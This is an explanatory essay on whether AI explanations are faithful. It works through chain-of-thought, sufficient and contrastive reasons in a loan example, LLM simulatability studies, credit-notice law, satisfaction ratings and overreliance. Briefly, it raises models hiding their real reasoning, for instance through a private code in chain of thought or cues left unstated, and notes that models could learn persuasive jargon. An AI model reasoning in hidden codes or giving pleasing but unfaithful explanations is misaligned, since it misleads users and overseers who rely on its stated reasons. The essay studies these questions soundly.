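### A whiteboard and a wiped memory

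In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) take the middle view that a chain of thought can be essential to an answer without explaining it. They ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. You would write what you needed to carry on, but not every calculation, and you might use abbreviations that only you understood.

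A language model works in a similar way. It reads the text so far, adds a word or part of a word, and starts again:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Sₖ is the text after k steps, M is the model's calculation, and ⊕ means "add to the end". Only the text passes from one step to the next, so the model has to work out anything else again.

Levy and colleagues illustrate the consequences with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. A program that writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 can use them to calculate the next number:

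1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42

The list is necessary for reaching 42, but it doesn't explain 42 because it omits the multiplication and addition. A different program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. The program would still reach 42, but the list would mislead anyone who read the numbers literally.

The example explains the mixed evidence well. A model can leave cues unmentioned because it only needs to write down what the next step requires, but its text can still be informative because hard problems require a lot. The private code is more speculative. A model could use one, but METR's researchers could usually follow the steps from clue to answer in plain English, so the words seem to have had roughly their ordinary meanings, at least in those tests.

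### People misreport their reasons too

People are often wrong about their own reasons, so it may seem unfair to expect machines to state their real ones. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case in 1977. In one of their studies, passers-by compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned position. This is close to a cue test on people, with position as the cue.

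In experiments on choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Many didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for choosing the face they had just rejected.

Kambhampati and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson for the view that people explain their decisions after the fact to teach or convince a listener, and that these explanations may reveal little about how the decisions were made. A loan officer could sincerely say that an applicant was refused for lack of collateral and be wrong about the real reason. Rejecting a machine's explanation merely because it is not perfectly faithful would therefore be unreasonable.

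But the comparison shows that people's accounts of themselves are weak evidence, which is a poor reason to accept equally weak accounts from a machine. A single model may also decide thousands of applications, so one hidden bias can affect far more people than one officer's would. A model is also much easier to check. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups of people because they couldn't make the same shopper choose again with no memory of the first time. Young ran his questions through the models more than 41,000 times, with and without cues. The bank can likewise rerun a model without the postcode as often as it likes, which it can't do with an officer who remembers the application.

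## Falsifiability: whether the decision changes when the stated reason is removed

If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan for lack of collateral, she can test the explanation by reapplying with collateral. If nothing else has changed and the bank refuses her again, she will reasonably feel misled. An explanation is falsifiable if the stated reason implies something people can check. Sreedharan and colleagues make this test part of soundness, but a bank can give a real reason for a refusal and still be unable to promise that removing that reason will change the decision.

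### Two refusals for lack of collateral

Suppose the bank scores applications out of 100, takes off points for each weakness and lends to anyone who scores at least 70. One applicant loses 35 points because she has no collateral and 20 because of her debts, which leaves her with 45. If she offers collateral, her score rises to 80 and she gets the loan. A second applicant loses 35 points for collateral and 35 for debts, which leaves her with 30. Collateral would raise her score only to 65, so the bank would still refuse her.

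"No collateral" is a true reason in both cases. Losing 35 points is enough to fail an otherwise perfect application, so neither woman could have got the loan without collateral. But only the first can count on approval if she provides it. The second might spend a year saving for an asset and be refused again.

Collateral played a part in the second refusal, even though fixing that weakness alone would not have changed the decision. Paying off her debts alone would not have changed it either, so testing one weakness at a time would wrongly suggest that neither mattered. Her letter should name both weaknesses and tell her that she has to fix both.

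### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Researchers who study explanations with formal logic distinguish two meanings of "the reason". A sufficient reason, or abductive explanation, is a set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the rest of the application contains. A contrastive reason, or explanation, is a set of facts that could reverse the decision if they changed and everything else stayed the same. Both sets must be minimal, with no unnecessary facts. In the terms of *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), the first kind explains why the bank refused and the second why it did not approve.

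*Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023) gives definitions that apply to any program that sorts cases into classes. Let v be the actual application, c the decision on it, and κ(x) the decision on any application x. A set of facts X is sufficient if

κ(x) = c for every x that matches v on all the facts in X

and a set Y is contrastive if

κ(x) ≠ c for at least one x that matches v on all the facts outside Y.

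The table applies these definitions to four refusals under the same scoring system.

| Points lost | Score | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral 35, debts 20 | 45 | Collateral | Collateral |
| Collateral 35, debts 35 | 30 | Collateral; or debts | Collateral and debts together |
| Collateral 20, debts 20 | 60 | Collateral and debts together | Collateral; or debts |
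| Collateral 35, debts 20, short employment 15 | 30 | Collateral; or debts and short employment together | Collateral and debts together; or collateral and short employment together |

The applicant has to fix both weaknesses in the second case, where either one is enough for a refusal, but only one in the third, where it takes both to cause a refusal. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) has an example with the same pattern as the third case.

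The fourth case shows how the two kinds of reason are connected. To get the loan, the applicant has to change at least one fact in each sufficient reason for refusing her. One reason is her lack of collateral, and the other is her debts combined with her short employment. So she has to fix her lack of collateral and either her debts or her short employment, and these two pairs are the contrastive reasons. Conversely, a set of facts can guarantee a refusal only if it blocks every route to approval.

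Mathematicians call a set that shares at least one member with every set in a collection a hitting set. If A is the collection of all sufficient reasons, C is the collection of all contrastive reasons, and MHS stands for "the minimal hitting sets of", then

A = MHS(C) and C = MHS(A).

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) traces this result to earlier work by the computer scientist Raymond Reiter. A bank that has found every reason of one kind can work out the other kind from those, without running its model again.

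A fact therefore belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one. In the first case, the applicant's debts belong to neither kind of reason. They lowered her score by 20 points, but the bank would have refused her even without them, and it would have approved the loan despite them if she had offered collateral.

Both kinds of reason are falsifiable, but they need different tests. Finding an applicant without collateral who got a loan would show that lack of collateral was not sufficient for refusal. Testing whether it was contrastive requires adding collateral to this application and seeing whether the bank approves it.

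Dowek (2023), in *Explanation*, defines an explanation as a general rule, with a general argument for it, applied to a particular case. In his example, a clerk tells a customer that the bank rejects all applications without a guarantor, someone who agrees to pay if the borrower does not. Dowek thinks an explanation allows the customer to improve her application. This one tells her that she needs a guarantor, but not that a guarantor would be enough, and confusing the two can lead to bad advice. Dowek also points out that a rule against lending to women would count as an explanation. It would be unfair, but customers could see it and object to it.

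The definition of a contrastive reason in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) requires only that the decision change for some new value of the facts, which need not be the value the applicant can offer. If an old car wins back only 10 of the 35 points, the first applicant reaches 55 and still gets no loan. A more useful letter would tell her how much collateral she needs. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) give an example of this kind, in which the bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan if she had worked for at least five years. They note that researchers devised such explanations to give people advice they could act on while keeping the details of the model secret.

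### Predicting a language model from its explanation

A language model has no list of deductions to inspect, and nobody can check its answer to every possible text, but researchers can test a sample. They work out how the model should answer related questions if its explanation is right, then ask it those questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, use the term counterfactual simulatability for how well an explanation predicts these answers. Unlike the cue test, which checks whether an explanation mentions an influence that a researcher planted, this test checks whether the model's stated reason holds in other cases.

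Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. The test has three steps.

1. **Write follow-up questions.** Another language model writes questions related to the explanation, such as whether penguins, ostriches, sparrows and bats can fly.
2. **Predict the answers.** People read the explanation and predict the model's answer to each question. They should predict "yes" for the three birds. The explanation implies nothing about bats, so that question drops out.
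3. **Ask the model.** It answers "no" for penguins and ostriches and "yes" for sparrows.

Chen and colleagues calculate two scores from the questions that remain:

precision = correct predictions ÷ all predictions

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions

In this invented example, precision is 1 out of 3, even though the model answered every question correctly. The test measures how well the explanation predicts the model's answers, whether or not they are right. Generality matters because an explanation can be precise by implying very little. For example, "Eagles can fly" would let people predict only the model's answers about eagles.

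Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes/no questions that require several facts. People's predictions were right 77% to 84% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing. On a second task, the models chose which of two replies to a post people had preferred. GPT-4 made the predictions in place of people, and precision was 85% to 93%. Reasoning written before the answer was no more precise overall than an explanation written afterwards.

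GPT-4 once answered that it was hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly was also hard to find there, but when asked, it answered "no". The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it would lead a reader to predict the wrong answer to the second question.

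An explanation can be faithful even when a prediction based on it fails. If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks but doesn't know that pigs are omnivores, it can deny that pigs can use chopsticks without contradicting itself. Chen and colleagues still count this as a failure, because checking what the model knows for every follow-up question would be slow and difficult. Precision therefore depends on the model's knowledge as well as the faithfulness of its explanations.

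Chen and colleagues also asked people how plausible they found the explanations. Among four explanations for the same question, plausibility barely correlated with precision (0.01 and 0.02 on two standard measures, where 1 is a perfect correlation). People's plausibility ratings correlated with one another at nearly 0.4, so disagreement between raters does not explain the lack of correlation. They conclude that training models on human approval may not make their explanations more precise. The models are old now, but the study is still useful evidence that a convincing explanation can be a bad guide to behaviour.

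#### Explanations of longer answers

In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues extended the method to longer answers, whose exact wording nobody could predict. They broke each explanation into small claims about what an answer should contain. If a model explains that a news summary should include the key event and some statistics, readers can check whether its summaries of other articles include them.

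| Task for GPT-4 Turbo | Precision | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.81 to 0.89 | 0.49 to 0.52 |
| Medical suggestions | 0.51 to 0.59 | 0.20 to 0.26 |

The explanations were therefore much less reliable for medical suggestions, where a mistaken expectation could do more harm. But the medical figures are harder to interpret, because the software that split explanations into claims did so correctly for only 57% of the medical explanations, compared with 96% for news, and people judged just 52 of the 90 medical follow-ups suitable for the test. Small changes in a patient's situation can also justify different advice. A model might tell someone with chest pain to exercise less hard, then tell someone who has the same pain and recently started a high-caffeine supplement to stop taking it. The first explanation may have been sound for the first patient but left out the conditions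 under which it applied.

#### Higher confidence with little gain in accuracy

Neither study measured how well people could have predicted the answers without an explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) did, with 28 volunteers. They saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. In a second phase they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. The table shows how often they were right.

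| How the researchers produced the follow-up | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added a fact for context | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Changed a quantity, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Had GPT-4 write it | 46% | 47% |
| Had Llama 3.3 write it | 58% | 58% |
| Had GPT-3.5 write it | 56% | 54% |

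Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some of that rise could come from having another chance to think about the question. But people who become much more confident in their predictions while barely improving them may rely on the model when they shouldn't.

The explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that people could apply directly to the follow-up. They sometimes misled people with persuasive but irrelevant details. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. This was one of the cases in which a correct prediction became incorrect.

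Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations help people anticipate a model's behaviour, but their results for people support this only weakly, because the gain and the sample are both small. Language models standing in for people gained much more from the explanations, with accuracy rising by about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one. However, these models made the same prediction as a person only about 60% of the time, so their gains are a poor guide to what people would gain.

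These studies mostly test whether a reason carries over to new cases, which is closer to testing a sufficient reason than a contrastive one. To test the loan explanation as a promise, the bank must add collateral to the same application and ask the model again. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the bank would need to run both versions many times. If the model refused the loan in 95 of 100 runs without collateral and 93 of 100 with it, "no collateral" would be a very poor explanation of the refusals.

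### When the bank changes its model

An explanation can pass every test when the bank sends it and fail by the time the applicant acts on it. Suppose the first applicant comes back with collateral after six months. The bank has since retrained its model on newer data, and debts like hers now lower a score by 35 points instead of 20. She scores 65, and the bank refuses her again.

The first explanation was true of the old model, so the new refusal does not show that it was false. If the bank has kept the old model, it can run her new application through it and confirm that she would have scored 80. According to Fresz and colleagues, the law might require that people can save an explanation to examine later and that they have a way to object. The applicant's saved letter will do little to settle a dispute, though, unless the bank can also say which version of the model it described.

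This would establish whether the bank told the truth in its first letter, but not whether it now owes her a loan. The bank could honour the explanation for a stated period, as a shop might honour a quoted price. This could be expensive if the new model correctly predicts that people with her debts often fail to repay. But if the bank does not honour the explanation, the applicant alone bears the loss from following its advice. At the least, the bank could warn her that its requirements may change, and suggest improvements that would leave her well above the pass mark. With a predicted score of 80, she would still have passed after a rise in the deduction for debts from 20 to 30.

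The applicant's circumstances may have changed too. A contrastive reason holds only if everything else stays the same. If she borrowed money to buy the asset, for example, her debts have grown.

With language models, the promise can fail even if nobody updates the model, because nothing makes it apply the same reason next time. Limpijankit and colleagues found that when they gave GPT-4 Turbo its original explanation along with the new case, its answers followed the explanation completely. A bank could use this method to apply a stated reason consistently to later applications, but that would not show that it was the reason for the first refusal.

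### What the law requires lenders to say

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to tell a refused applicant the specific, principal reasons that actually led to the decision. The lender cannot merely say that she failed to reach the qualifying score, so it also cannot merely say that an algorithm rejected her. But US law does not require the lender to promise her a loan if she removes those reasons.

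The regulator's official interpretation requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (quoted in Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any principal reason. It generally gives no more than four reasons, because a longer list is unlikely to help the applicant.

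The interpretation allows various methods of choosing the reasons. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and names the factors on which she fell furthest below that average. Suppose those people lose an average of 10 points for collateral and 15 for debts. The first applicant lost 35 and 20, so she fell short by 25 and 5. The lender would name collateral first and might add her debts, even though paying off her debts alone would not get her the loan and providing collateral alone would.

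The US rules have changed recently, but the duty to give reasons remains. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a circular that the duty applies in full to decisions made with complex algorithms. It withdrew the circular in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. In April 2026 it published a final rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending policy could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule kept the notice requirement and the ban on treating people differently because of characteristics such as sex or race. The statute and the official interpretation of the notice requirement also still apply.

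The Court of Justice of the European Union came closer to asking for contrastive reasons in its 2025 ruling on the Austrian mobile phone customer, case C-203/22. It held that a complex formula is not an adequate explanation, and suggested that a company could give an adequate one by telling the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. For the first loan applicant, this would mean saying that collateral would have raised her score to 80.

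The ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose relevant rules cover decisions that are wholly automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. A bank may fall outside them if a loan officer genuinely makes the final decision. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore describe the regulation too broadly when they say it gives people a right to contestable explanations of all machine decisions that affect them.

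Article 86 of the EU's AI Act could help in that situation. It covers significant, harmful decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, even if a person makes the final decision. The affected person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, and it does not require the decision to change if one of those elements does.

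The EU has also amended the law to delay the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Article 86 depends on which systems count as high-risk, so the delay will probably limit its use until then. The delay does not affect the ruling on the GDPR.

### When tests of faithfulness disagree

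A lender that wants its notices to be accurate needs a way to check them, and the available tests can give opposite answers. Shanklin and colleagues examine eight. Two of them closely resemble the tests for sufficient and contrastive reasons:

sufficiency = support for the decision − support when only the stated reasons remain

comprehensiveness = support for the decision − support when the stated reasons are gone

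Low values are better for sufficiency and high values for comprehensiveness. In the loan example, a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0. If the bank gives "no collateral" as its only reason for refusing the applicant who lost 35 points twice, sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, the best possible value, because lack of collateral leads to a refusal on its own. Removing that reason still leaves a refusal, so comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst possible value. For an applicant who lost 20 points twice and was given the same reason, both values are 1, which is the worst possible for sufficiency and the best possible for comprehensiveness.

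A third test checks how well the importance an explanation assigns to each factor predicts changes in the model's output. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that measurement error does not account for this. An explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is accurate, but "no collateral" could mean either that the lack of collateral was enough for the refusal or that the refusal depended on it. Someone has to decide which claim a notice makes before testing whether it is true.

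They illustrate the choice with a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing credit notices. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference between their scores among the factors. It switches the factors one at a time from the reference's values to the applicant's, in every order, and averages how much switching each factor changes the score. These averages are a kind of Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. The notice then names the factors with the largest shares.

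Problems arise when factors interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a higher score means a higher predicted risk of default. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the score only when they occur together. The factor switched first adds nothing and the one switched second adds 4, so averaging over both orders gives each factor 2.

| Factor | Share under the procedure | Drop in the score if corrected alone |
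|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and recent applications. Suppose the applicant's score is 3.5 too high for approval. Correcting either of the named factors alone would not get her the loan, but correcting either of the two unnamed factors would. If the bank has wrongly recorded how much credit she uses, correcting that error would get her the loan, but the notice gives her no reason to look for it.

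Ranking factors by what each would achieve on its own does not solve the problem. Suppose instead that the score rises by 4 if either weakness is present. Correcting only one would not change the score, so this ranking would give both factors zero. The same happens to the applicant with two deductions of 35, since neither improvement alone gets her the loan. Shanklin and colleagues therefore do not propose a replacement rule, but think a lender should have to justify its choice by the purpose of the notice.

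The purpose of a notice makes it clearer whom to compare the applicant with. The Wells Fargo researchers allow several reference profiles, but illustrate their procedure with someone who is better than most applicants on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues prefer an applicant close to the line between approval and refusal, because the notice has to explain why this application was not approved. The woman who scored 45 falls short of a perfect applicant on both collateral and debts, but she falls short of an approved applicant with the same debts only on collateral, which is what she needs to fix.

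Credit notices are also meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders state the grounds for their decisions, and this purpose can call for different reasons. Suppose the same woman also loses 5 points because of her postcode, which leaves her with 40. Collateral would still raise her score to 75 and get her the loan, so her postcode is not part of any sufficient or contrastive reason for the refusal. The most useful letter for her would mention only collateral, but a regulator checking for discrimination would also need to know about the postcode.

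## Satisfaction: what users' ratings of explanations measure

It is far easier for a lender to find out whether applicants like a refusal notice than whether the notice is accurate, and researchers who evaluate explanations face the same difficulty. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, cite two reviews which found that many studies judge explanations mainly by users' self-reported satisfaction, trust or confidence.

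### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues introduced the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which many researchers use, in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). They define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. In the version in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), people rate seven statements from 1 to 5. One is "From the explanation, I know how the [software] works", and another is that the explanation "seems complete". The other five cover whether the explanation is satisfying, detailed enough, useful to the person's goals and helpful for using the system, and whether it shows how accurate the system is.

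No statement concerns whether the stated reason is the real one, which users could not judge anyway.

Hoffman and colleagues concluded that their scale is valid, but their evidence is thin. At a meeting of researchers in the field, 35 people judged which draft statements were essential or useful for measuring satisfaction. Ratings on the different statements were also closely consistent, although they would be if they all reflected the same pleasant impression. In a more direct test, eight students and junior researchers rated good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones averaged 43 points and the bad ones 30, a large gap but only marginally significant with so few people.

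The bad explanations were sparse, contained irrelevant details and made some false statements. Any of these faults could have lowered the ratings, and nobody rated an explanation that was well written but false. *Measures for explainable AI* itself warns that people may say they are satisfied even when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

### When explanations become less correct

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made explanations less correct in measured steps and compared what people could do with how they felt. They showed 200 people a series of wavy lines, each of which an AI had supposedly sorted into class A or class B. There was no AI, and the researchers had generated random lines and added a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) to a short stretch of each. The random parts had peaks and valleys of a similar size, so people could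 not spot the important stretch by eye.

The explanation was a coloured highlight meant to show which part of the line the AI based its decision on. For one group, the highlight covered that part exactly. For the other three, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it fell on that part. People practised on 20 lines, with the AI's decision revealed after each, and then predicted its decisions on 20 more without feedback. Guessing would get half of them right. Finally, they described the pattern they thought the AI used and rated five statements adapted from the satisfaction scale.

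| Correctness of the highlight | Average share of predictions right | People with at least 16 of 20 right | People who described the pattern correctly | Share who said they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23 of 51 | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 70% | 54.4% | None | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | None | 2 of 48 | 37% |

Prediction fell much more steeply than the ratings. People with fully correct highlights beat guessing by 19 percentage points, while those with 70% and 55% correctness beat it by about 4 and 2.5. The share who said they understood the AI fell by only about a third. In the two groups with the worst highlights, nobody predicted more than 15 of the 20 decisions, yet 40% and 37% still said they understood how it worked. (The group with 85% correctness got 62.5% right, and the experiment could not settle whether this was a real drop from 69%.)

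The ratings were also a poor guide to which individuals understood. The five ratings correlated with one another at 0.65 to 0.83, but none correlated with prediction above 0.24, so they consistently measured something other than, for the most part, the ability to predict the AI. The correlations with prediction were higher in the group with fully correct highlights, at 0.28 to 0.43, but even there they came mainly from people who predicted well. At 85% correctness, most of the correlations were already close to zero.

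The ratings still carried some information as group averages. A developer who tried two versions on hundreds of users could probably tell from their average ratings which was better. But each person in the experiment saw only one version, as a loan applicant sees only one letter, so they had nothing to compare it with.

Baer and colleagues treat the ratings as exploratory, and with about 50 people in each group, the size of the drop from 59% to 40% is uncertain. Everyone received some explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether poor highlights misled people or merely failed to help them. A highlight on an abstract line is also very different from a written reason. A reader, at least one who owns a house, may notice an error in a sentence about collateral more easily than a poor highlight.

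### Understanding more without feeling more satisfied

Ratings can also fail to rise when explanations improve. *Relevant Irrelevance* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations that show what does not matter to a decision. Such an explanation changes the irrelevant features of a case as much as possible without changing the decision. For a loan, this would mean telling an applicant that the bank would have refused her whatever her sex.

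In the experiment, 131 people predicted whether an image-recognition program would label a shoe an ankle boot or a sneaker. Those who saw the new kind of explanation predicted better than those who saw no explanation or only counterfactuals, which were pictures altered just enough to change the label. The three groups that received explanations gave nearly the same average satisfaction ratings, between 3.54 and 3.65 out of 5. Mertes and colleagues say they used Hoffman's satisfaction scale, but the items they list, which include wariness and likeability, are not the ones on it. The ratings therefore reflect people's general attitude more than satisfaction as Hoffman defines it.

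*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) cites two other studies of counterfactual explanations. In one, the explanations increased satisfaction and trust without improving people's predictions. In the other, they improved predictions without reliably increasing confidence or trust.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), however, describes a questionnaire about transparency, usability and how easily people could simulate a system, and its scores correlated with performance. Questions about a specific ability may well be more informative than questions about satisfaction. But the researchers assembled the scale after seeing their data, and people may rate an explanation highly because they did well at the task.

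Shymanski and colleagues found signs of this second effect. People who did better on the test gave higher ratings to the practice session and to the helpfulness of the explanations. These ratings were more closely related to performance than to the kind of explanation people had received.

### Why people feel they understand

People overestimate how well they understand complicated mechanisms, and often notice only when they try to explain them. Someone may be sure she knows how a zip works, for example, until she has to say what the slider does. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002.

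Chromik and colleagues found the same illusion with AI in 2021. According to Shymanski and colleagues, people who received explanations of individual decisions overrated their understanding of the system, especially if they were not experts in the subject, and lowered their ratings after taking a test on how it worked. People can easily mistake an explanation of one decision for an explanation of the whole system. For example, a loan applicant who reads "no collateral" may feel she knows how the bank lends, although she has learned only one fact about her own case.

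#### Explanations with nothing in them

Psychologists call explanations that add no information "placebic", after medical placebos. Ellen Langer and two colleagues introduced the idea in 1978, when they showed that people would accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience. Eiband and colleagues applied it to AI in 2019 with a program that recommended healthy choices. People trusted the program more when it gave reasons, and uninformative reasons raised their trust as much as real ones.

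Shymanski and colleagues tested whether satisfaction ratings distinguish between the two. They asked 189 Americans to choose the best age, from 62 to 70, for imaginary people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the best answer. A third also read a useful explanation, for example that this person will live a long time and so should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another third read a placebic one, for example that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The rest got no explanation. All three groups then took a test without help.

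| Explanation in practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| Useful | 2.52 years |
| Placebic | 3.05 years |
| None | 2.87 years |

The useful explanations clearly outperformed the placebic ones, which were no better than giving no explanation. Yet the two groups were about equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave the explanations, with ratings within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale.

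This is weaker evidence against satisfaction ratings than it first appears. The result only just passed the test for equality (p = 0.048), and one of the three statements behind it was "I enjoyed the AI agent", which has little to do with explanations. The researchers could show neither a difference nor equality for the other two ratings, which covered the practice session and how much the explanations had helped. People were also no more satisfied with practice when they received placebic explanations than when they received none.

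The results of earlier studies of placebic explanations also vary. In one that Shymanski and colleagues cite, empty reasons increased trust when people thought a human had given them, but not when they thought a machine had. The safest conclusion is that an empty explanation sometimes pleases people as much as a real one, so a high rating doesn't show which kind they received.

#### Jargon that fills a gap

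A circular explanation restates what it is supposed to explain. People are fairly good at noticing this when the explanation is in plain words, but much worse when it contains technical terms. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) studied this effect in nine experiments with 6,698 people.

In one example, people read explanations of why some candy gives off sparks when crushed. The plain version, "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light", explained nothing. A version that mentioned colliding "charged leptons" and electromagnetic waves explained no more to a reader who doesn't know what a lepton is. Adding such jargon raised satisfaction by about 0.7 points in a study where ratings averaged around 3. Replacing the plain words with jargon raised it by 0.4 points, even though people found these versions harder to understand.

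When the explanation was complete, describing each step from the static electricity produced by crushing sugar to the light that people see, adding jargon no longer made a detectable difference to satisfaction. Replacing plain words with jargon lowered satisfaction.

Cruz and Lombrozo think people notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the unfamiliar term fills it. When they asked people how many gaps an explanation had, jargon lowered the ratings much more for circular explanations than for complete ones. Invented words such as "dryholysis" worked too, so people can't have been learning anything from the terms. Jargon also made the writer seem more expert, but that can't be the whole reason it works, because it did the same for complete explanations without making them more satisfying.

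Applicants could be more satisfied with a bank's rejection letter that is harder to understand. "We refused your application because it did not qualify" would annoy most applicants. "Your application fell outside our risk-adjusted affordability parameters" may annoy them less, although it tells them no more. A bank could easily write the second sentence without meaning to deceive anyone.

It may be reasonable to find jargon reassuring. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that readers may treat a technical term as a placeholder for something experts know, and in several of the experiments jargon made people more willing to defer to experts. Deferring makes sense when the term comes from physics, because physicists can say what it means and others can check, but less so when the bank coined the term for its own letters, unless somebody at the bank will explain it when the applicant calls.

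Two simple interventions reduced the effect. In one experiment, people had to answer a follow-up question the circular explanation didn't equip them to answer. In another, they had to explain the phenomenon themselves. Afterwards, they were less satisfied with circular explanations that contained jargon and saw more gaps in them, although jargon still gave these explanations some advantage. Most people who tried to explain the phenomenon couldn't reproduce the technical terms they had just read.

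Cruz and Lombrozo warn that language models could learn to use jargon because people respond well to it. They also cite evidence that merely expecting an algorithm to be able to explain itself makes people feel they understand more.

### What explained advice does to decisions

A mistaken feeling of understanding does the most harm when someone acts on it. For example, a loan officer who gets recommendations from a program has to decide when to overrule them. Explanations should help her by exposing bad reasoning, but they may instead make every recommendation more persuasive.

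Early studies seemed encouraging because people made more accurate decisions when programs explained their advice. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in the studies it reviewed, the program alone was more accurate than people were, with or without its help. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the program's help, while the program alone was right 87% of the time. In such cases, anything that makes people follow the program's advice more often will improve their results.

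Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the program was only about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. Everyone in the assisted groups saw the program's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words for the reviews and a written argument for the logic questions.

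People and the program together did better than either alone on every task, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance further. The explanations often made people more accurate when the program was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a bank's program is right about 80 of 100 loan applications. Without explanations, a loan officer accepts 72 of its 80 correct recommendations and overrules 10 of its 20 wrong ones, so she makes 82 correct decisions. With explanations, she accepts 76 of the correct recommendations but overrules only 6 of the wrong ones, which again makes 82. The bank sees no change in accuracy, but four applicants now get wrong decisions that the officer would have corrected without the explanations.

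In a pilot study, the problem was smaller when the program highlighted evidence for the other answer as well as its own. One beer review began with praise and ended with a complaint, and a reader who saw only the praise highlighted could easily stop reading there. The researchers then tried showing evidence for both sides only when the program was unsure. This seemed to push people's agreement with the program in the right direction but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

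#### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh whether an explanation is worth the effort of using. In their experiments, explanations reduced overreliance (accepting wrong advice) when doing the task alone, or checking an answer without an explanation, took a lot of work. Overreliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand, because people stopped using them, and fell when people could earn a bonus for accuracy.

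This may explain why explanations did not help in Bansal's experiments with reviews, since reading a short beer review takes little more effort than studying its highlighted words. It also means that overreliance is partly a choice, and that a bank can influence it by giving loan officers more time or rewarding them for catching errors.

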